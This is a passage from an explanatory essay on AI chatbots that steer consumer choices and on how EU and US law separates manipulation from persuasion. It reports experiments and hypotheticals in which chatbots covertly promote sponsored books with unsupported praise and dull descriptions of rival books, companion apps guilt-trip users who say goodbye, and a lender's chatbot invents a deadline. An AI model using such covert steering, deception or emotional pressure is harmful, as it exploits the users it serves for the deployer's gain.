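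Disclosure may not solve the problem. The labels lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had sized the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so labels may still help a little. The detection figure for this version is hard to interpret, because participants who had read that the chatbot would promote some books might not have called the promotion a bias.

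The chatbot told to hide its intent beat the 20% baseline by about half as much as the persuading chatbot without that instruction. Its writing was less one-sided, which made its intent harder to detect but also made it less persuasive. The weakest persuader of the three versions was therefore also the clearest case of manipulation on the hidden-influence account.

In the transcripts, the chatbots praised sponsored books, linked them to the customer's stated tastes, and wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an ordinary one. They often made claims about a book's reception that had no support in the catalogue, but they rarely stated outright falsehoods. Warnings about the other books and dull descriptions of them best predicted success, though this is only a correlation, since the chatbots chose their own tactics. A customer who is suspicious only of the praise will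 miss these tactics.

Other results are more reassuring. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. If the persuasive chatbots had pushed people into books they did not want, more of their users should have taken the dollar. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion versions, so most of those who had kept it still did.

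Salvi and colleagues' conclusion that the chatbots produced genuine conviction may be too strong. Most participants in every version preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, and in a pilot almost everyone took the money when the offer was two dollars. People who barely want any of the books will give up a recommended one about as readily as one they found themselves. Also, only roughly 35% had kept their book, so a fall of 5 points means that about one in seven of them gave it up on learning how the chatbot had sold it to them. There was no significant fall with the search page.

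### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

The book experiment shows what a chatbot can do when instructed, but not what companies actually deploy. Some evidence on that comes from AI companions, chatbots that apps such as Replika and Character.ai market as friends or partners. The companies behind these apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so they gain when users stay longer.

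De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave a companion app. They first checked whether users say goodbye. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share passed half among the most engaged users. A farewell allows the app to detect that a user is about to leave while it can still try to keep them.

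For the audit, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular companion apps. In each of 1,200 conversations, it chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. The apps answered 37% of these goodbyes with one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or hinting at something they would miss.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, replies of this kind increased people's activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. The comparison is with people who had just said they were leaving and presumably had little more to type. People's reasons for staying are more revealing than the size of the increase, because they stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. This fits the idea of manipulation better than any result from the bookshop, where participants rated the chatbots above the search page.

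In a final experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, especially when the messages were needy or coercive. Competition might therefore discourage the crudest tactics, but it would do less to discourage messages that merely make people curious.

De Freitas and colleagues measured time spent and messages sent, so their results don't show that a companion could persuade its user to buy something. The transcripts also can't show whether a developer asked for the guilt trip or the model learned it in training. The accounts of manipulation disagreed about the flattering shop chatbot over this same question.

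### From free books to real purchases

The chatbot's 39 points and television's 1% measure different things, so they don't show that AI is dozens of times more powerful than television advertising. Television advertising has to reach people who are doing something else and affect what they buy days later. Participants in the book experiment had already agreed to choose a book, and the chatbot only had to influence which one. They couldn't leave without choosing and didn't spend their own money, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot makes people spend more.

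Even so, sponsors pay to redirect choices. The setting is also realistic, since many people consult a chatbot when they have decided to buy something but don't know what. Salvi and colleagues cite market research finding that 30 to 45% of American consumers already used generative AI to research and compare products.

The effect could be weaker or stronger for expensive purchases. Someone choosing a laptop or a loan has more reason to check the advice, and real shoppers can look elsewhere, whereas the researchers asked participants not to search the web for the books. But a loan is harder to judge than a novel, and a real seller could learn about a customer over months and promote products that suit the customer's tastes. The experiment lasted one session, and the promoted books were chosen at random.

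The harm could also be much larger than in the experiment. Steering a reader from one novel to another does little harm, especially when the promoted books are on average just as good. But a company that promotes whatever earns it the highest margin may steer customers to worse products, and a worse loan could cost a customer thousands of dollars.

A retailer could learn more than any laboratory about how strongly an AI shopping assistant steers purchases. It could randomly vary its assistant's instructions, then compare how much customers spend, how much they return and whether they buy from it again. It already keeps most of the records it would need, but it has no obvious reason to publish unflattering results.

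## Whether the law can separate manipulation from persuasion

A chatbot told to sell books can steer many customers, as can a good bookseller. A law against manipulation has to prohibit it without also prohibiting ordinary persuasion. The most direct attempt to do this is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025.

### How the EU wrote its ban

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to ban AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The ban would have done almost nothing for shoppers, because the evidence that subliminal advertising works is weak and the harm from a bad purchase is usually financial.

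The European Parliament wanted a broader ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, its amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and financial and economic harm. Another change extended the ban from systems meant to modify behaviour to systems that merely have that effect. But the final text also contains two limits that the 2021 draft lacked, the words "appreciably" and "significant". A practice now breaks the ban only if it meets four conditions:

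1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

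The ban also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. A company that breaks it risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) sets out how the European Commission interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Until it does, they are the best indication of what the ban covers. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because the fines for breaking it are the highest in the Act.

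### Where the Commission draws the line

Under the Commission's reading of "purposefully manipulative", a system can break the ban if it learned to manipulate from its training data or its rewards, even if no human wanted it to. The clothing shop whose chatbot learned to flatter lonely customers could therefore not defend itself by saying that nobody intended it to. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the company took appropriate precautions. This is close to the carelessness condition that Klenk's account of manipulation suggests.

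The Commission is less convincing on persuasion, which it describes as transparent influence that explains the system's objectives, gives people relevant and accurate information, and respects their autonomy. It describes manipulation as covert "in most cases" and often exploiting psychological weaknesses. Plenty of harmless advertising fits neither description, such as a beer commercial that shows a mountain stream. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. This protects the beer commercial but does not explain how showing the stream differs from a manipulative technique.

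Under the Commission's guidelines, using AI to match advertisements to people's preferences is likewise not inherently manipulative. The Commission regards it as persuasion when a system reads customers' emotions with their knowledge to improve service. A system is manipulative if it secretly reads emotions to work out when a customer is most likely to buy, and then offers products at higher prices. Because these examples differ both in secrecy and in who benefits, they don't settle whether a shop manipulates its customers when it openly reads their emotions and uses them to charge more.

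The AI Act has no separate rule for neurotechnology. Recital 29 names brain-machine interfaces and virtual reality as technologies that could make manipulation easier, because they give more control over what a person perceives. The Commission adds "dream-hacking and brain spyware". Its example is a headset-controlled game in which AI secretly trains the player's brain to reveal things such as bank details, which is closer to theft than to marketing. If a headset company used attention data to time its offers, the ban would apply only if the same four conditions were met as for any other seller. The ban probably would not cover the Coors campaign, because the first condition requires an AI system, and a film and a soundtrack are not one.

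### A $10 book and a ruinous loan

Suppose a retailer tells its chatbot to steer customers to sponsored books and hide the steering. A customer asks for a thriller and buys a sponsored one for $10. This meets the first condition because the retailer is using an AI system. It probably meets the second too, because the steering is covert and any invented praise for the book would be deceptive.

The third condition is arguable. The retailer's objective is to change what customers buy, and the Commission says an informed decision includes understanding how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. This customer did not know the chatbot was working for a sponsor. The retailer could reply that the chatbot only made one thriller sound better than another, which is a minor influence.

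The fourth condition is not met. The customer has lost $10 at most, and has a thriller that may be as good as the one she would have chosen. The chatbot is therefore lawful under Article 5(1)(a), however well it works.

Suppose a man who owes money on three credit cards asks a lender's chatbot for help. The lender trained it to close loans. It emphasizes the low monthly payment, leaves out the total cost and falsely says that the offer ends tonight. He signs the loan agreement, cannot keep up with the payments and loses his home.

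The first two conditions are met, since the deadline was a lie and it doesn't matter whether a person or the training process came up with it. The third is fairly clear too, because he could not make an informed decision without knowing the total cost. Losing a home is plainly significant harm. The lender's best defence is to dispute causation by arguing that he would have taken a bad loan somewhere else, or that he defaulted because he lost his job. The guidelines exclude harm from outside factors that a company could not reasonably foresee, but a lender that knew about three unpaid cards could foresee a default.

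An authority would probably have an easier case under Article 5(1)(b), the neighbouring ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission says such a situation can include over-indebtedness, and gives the example of an algorithm that targets predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes. The ban does not require that the system impair an informed decision, so it could cover a chatbot that told the man everything and relied on his desperation.

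Many retail cases would fall between the book and the loan. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b) because anyone may experience it, but exploiting it can still breach Article 5(1)(a). Whether the flattering chatbot that sells clothes breaches that provision depends on the harm. One unwanted coat is surely not enough. A customer who spends several thousand euros over a year has a better case, since the Commission takes cumulative effects into account, but neither the Act nor the guidelines set an amount at which her losses become significant.

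### Too narrow and too vague

The book example illustrates the main complaint that the ban is too narrow. A company can take a little from a great many people without significantly harming any of them. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European federation of consumer groups, puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at at least €7.9 billion a year. That is about €18 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also says the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant", so on its reading small losses do not breach the ban, however many people suffer them.

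Causation is also a problem, though a smaller one. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the sponsored choices made with the chatbot that hid its intent would probably have happened anyway, and no individual could prove that the chatbot caused hers. But authorities need only show that the technique is likely to distort behaviour and reasonably likely to cause significant harm, without proving that it affected a particular person. They could show this with an experiment on a group. Getting the evidence is difficult because the company holds the logs.

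Businesses worry instead that they cannot tell in advance what is lawful. The Future of Privacy Forum finds the threshold high but some of its elements "highly subjective", such as influence on how people form values and opinions. "Appreciably", "materially" and "significant" all require judgements of degree, and the Commission repeatedly says that authorities must decide case by case. The complaint is fair, given how large the fines are. Still, the harm threshold protects most ordinary sellers from the vagueness. A bookshop, for example, doesn't need to know exactly where persuasion ends if nothing it sells could do a customer significant harm.

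Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points to another gap, which is that the AI Act's drafters did not have relationships between people and chatbots in mind. In September 2026, the Commission proposed a separate law, the EU KIDS Act, which would require companion and general chatbots open to minors to avoid features likely to create emotional dependency. The proposal would not extend this protection to lonely adults.

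### Consumer law without the harm threshold

The EU's older consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, does not require significant harm. It bans misleading and aggressive practices by any trader that targets EU consumers. An authority need only show that a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have taken. Even accurate information can be misleading if the trader presents it in a way that distorts the decision. The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, including search results that hide paid placement.

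The secretly sponsored $10 book is therefore probably illegal in the EU already, because the sponsorship is concealed. The retailer could fix that with a label, but labels barely reduced the steering in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. To stop a chatbot that discloses its sponsors and tells no lies, an authority would have to show that its way of talking was aggressive or otherwise unfair. The authority would still have to separate manipulation from persuasion, though with a lower threshold for harm.

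Enforcement has been poor in any case. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* cites a 2022 study for the European Commission, which found that 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers used at least one dark pattern.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. But it does not apply to practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers, and it binds only platforms, so it does not cover a shop that sells its own goods on its own website. According to a policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026), the article also gives consumers no concrete rights they can use against a platform. The law firm Goodwin (2025) points out that EU laws describe dark patterns in varying terms, such as "coerce", "deceive" and "subvert", which confuses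 companies and could lead several authorities to pursue the same conduct.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the 2005 directive. Neither the Parliament nor the member states' governments had taken a position when the proposal appeared. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 reuses the wording of the Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative interfaces and would extend the ban to every trader with an online interface. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in the cross-border cases that the Commission would handle itself.

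Besides this general ban, the proposal blacklists ten designs, which would be illegal in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups among the ten. A blacklist avoids the philosophical problem because an inspector who finds a pre-ticked box doesn't have to decide whether it bypassed anyone's reason. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the list for this reason in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She writes that existing law often prohibited such tricks already, but regulators had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments, and the tricks kept spreading.

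It is less clear whether blacklists can deal with chatbots. The dull descriptions of rival books in the book experiment are nothing like a pre-ticked box, and banning dull descriptions would be absurd. Most such cases would fall under the general ban, so an authority would again have to argue about whether they involved manipulation.

Companion apps are a more promising target. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, so an app that makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye could break consumer law without selling anything. For features that encourage compulsive use, including some AI interactions, the proposal mostly requires companies to let users turn them off. Domínguez de Olazábal compares this to cookie banners, and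 would rather not make people responsible for protecting themselves from designs that companies test and profit from.

The proposal also restricts targeted advertising less than the Commission once considered. Article 12 bans advertising based on profiling where the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or where it uses sensitive categories of personal data. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment would also have banned personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities more generally, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 omits that ban. A company that guesses from an adult's late-night messages that she is lonely, and times its offers accordingly, might fall outside Article 12.

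BEUC supported the plan and called for clear rules against websites exploiting consumers' vulnerabilities. In *Eine verpasste Chance*, a commentary for the German site netzpolitik.org, Ingo Dachwitz (2026) called the proposal a missed opportunity that leaves consumers unprotected from online tracking and the trade in their data. Retail associations quoted in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) asked legislators to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps in the law, and to avoid placing new burdens on law-abiding companies.

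The technology industry's objections are more specific. According to Peters (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, the trade association CCIA Europe says several authorities would police the same chatbots under different laws. It also fears that the ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice could cover reminders to turn on two-step login. That is a reasonable concern about the drafting, and an exception for security messages would fix it.

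CCIA Europe also criticises the proposal's definition of vulnerable consumers, which would cover people whose judgement is impaired by serious circumstances such as addiction or financial distress. It predicts that companies would have to monitor customers to find out who is vulnerable. This fear seems exaggerated for targeted advertising and pricing, since the proposal's articles on these practices state that traders need not process extra personal data for this purpose. But a chatbot that talks to a customer about his debts already has the information, so its owner can hardly claim not to know.

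### The American approach and the free-speech limit

The United States has no equivalent of Article 5(1)(a). The main federal consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), relies on a general law against deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

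"Substantial injury" differs from the EU's "significant harm". Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to many people can be substantial. A retailer that covertly overcharged ten million customers by $10 each could therefore face an unfairness case in America, but each customer's loss would probably be too small to count as significant harm under Article 5(1)(a).

The FTC sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent and deliberately made cancelling difficult. Amazon settled in September 2025 without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to pay a $1 billion penalty and set aside $1.5 billion for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. The FTC did not have to show that Amazon had bypassed anyone's reasoning. The case also relied on a 2010 law about online subscriptions that allows penalties, whereas the FTC usually cannot fine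 a company for a first breach of general consumer protection law.

The FTC has been more tentative about AI chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies make money from engagement, but it did not accuse them of wrongdoing. Its earlier AI cases mostly concerned ordinary deception by companies that had exaggerated what their products could do.

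Any broader American law would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects advertising to some extent. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *Central Hudson*, the government may ban misleading advertising. To restrict truthful advertising for a lawful product, it must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. The government could therefore ban a chatbot from lying about a book, but it would have to meet this test to stop the chatbot from making very persuasive but truthful claims about it.

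The most relevant precedent is probably *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Drug companies bought pharmacy records showing what each doctor prescribed and used them to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont restricted this use of the records, partly because it made the pitches so effective. The Supreme Court struck down the law, holding that a state may not suppress speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. A law against using a customer's mood to tailor truthful sales messages would face the same objection.

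The decision leaves some room for legislators. The Court objected that Vermont had singled out marketers while letting others use the same records, and suggested that a more general privacy law would be easier to defend. This favours limits on what companies may collect and share, such as the state laws on neural data, over limits on how they may persuade. Courts also haven't settled whether everything a chatbot produces is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that a chatbot's output is speech. But a retailer's product recommendation looks much more like conventional advertising than a companion chatbot's conversation does.

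Disclosure rules are the safest option constitutionally, because courts are more lenient towards laws that require sellers to state plain facts. American legislators could probably require a shopping chatbot to label its sponsored products, but such labels made little difference in the book experiment.
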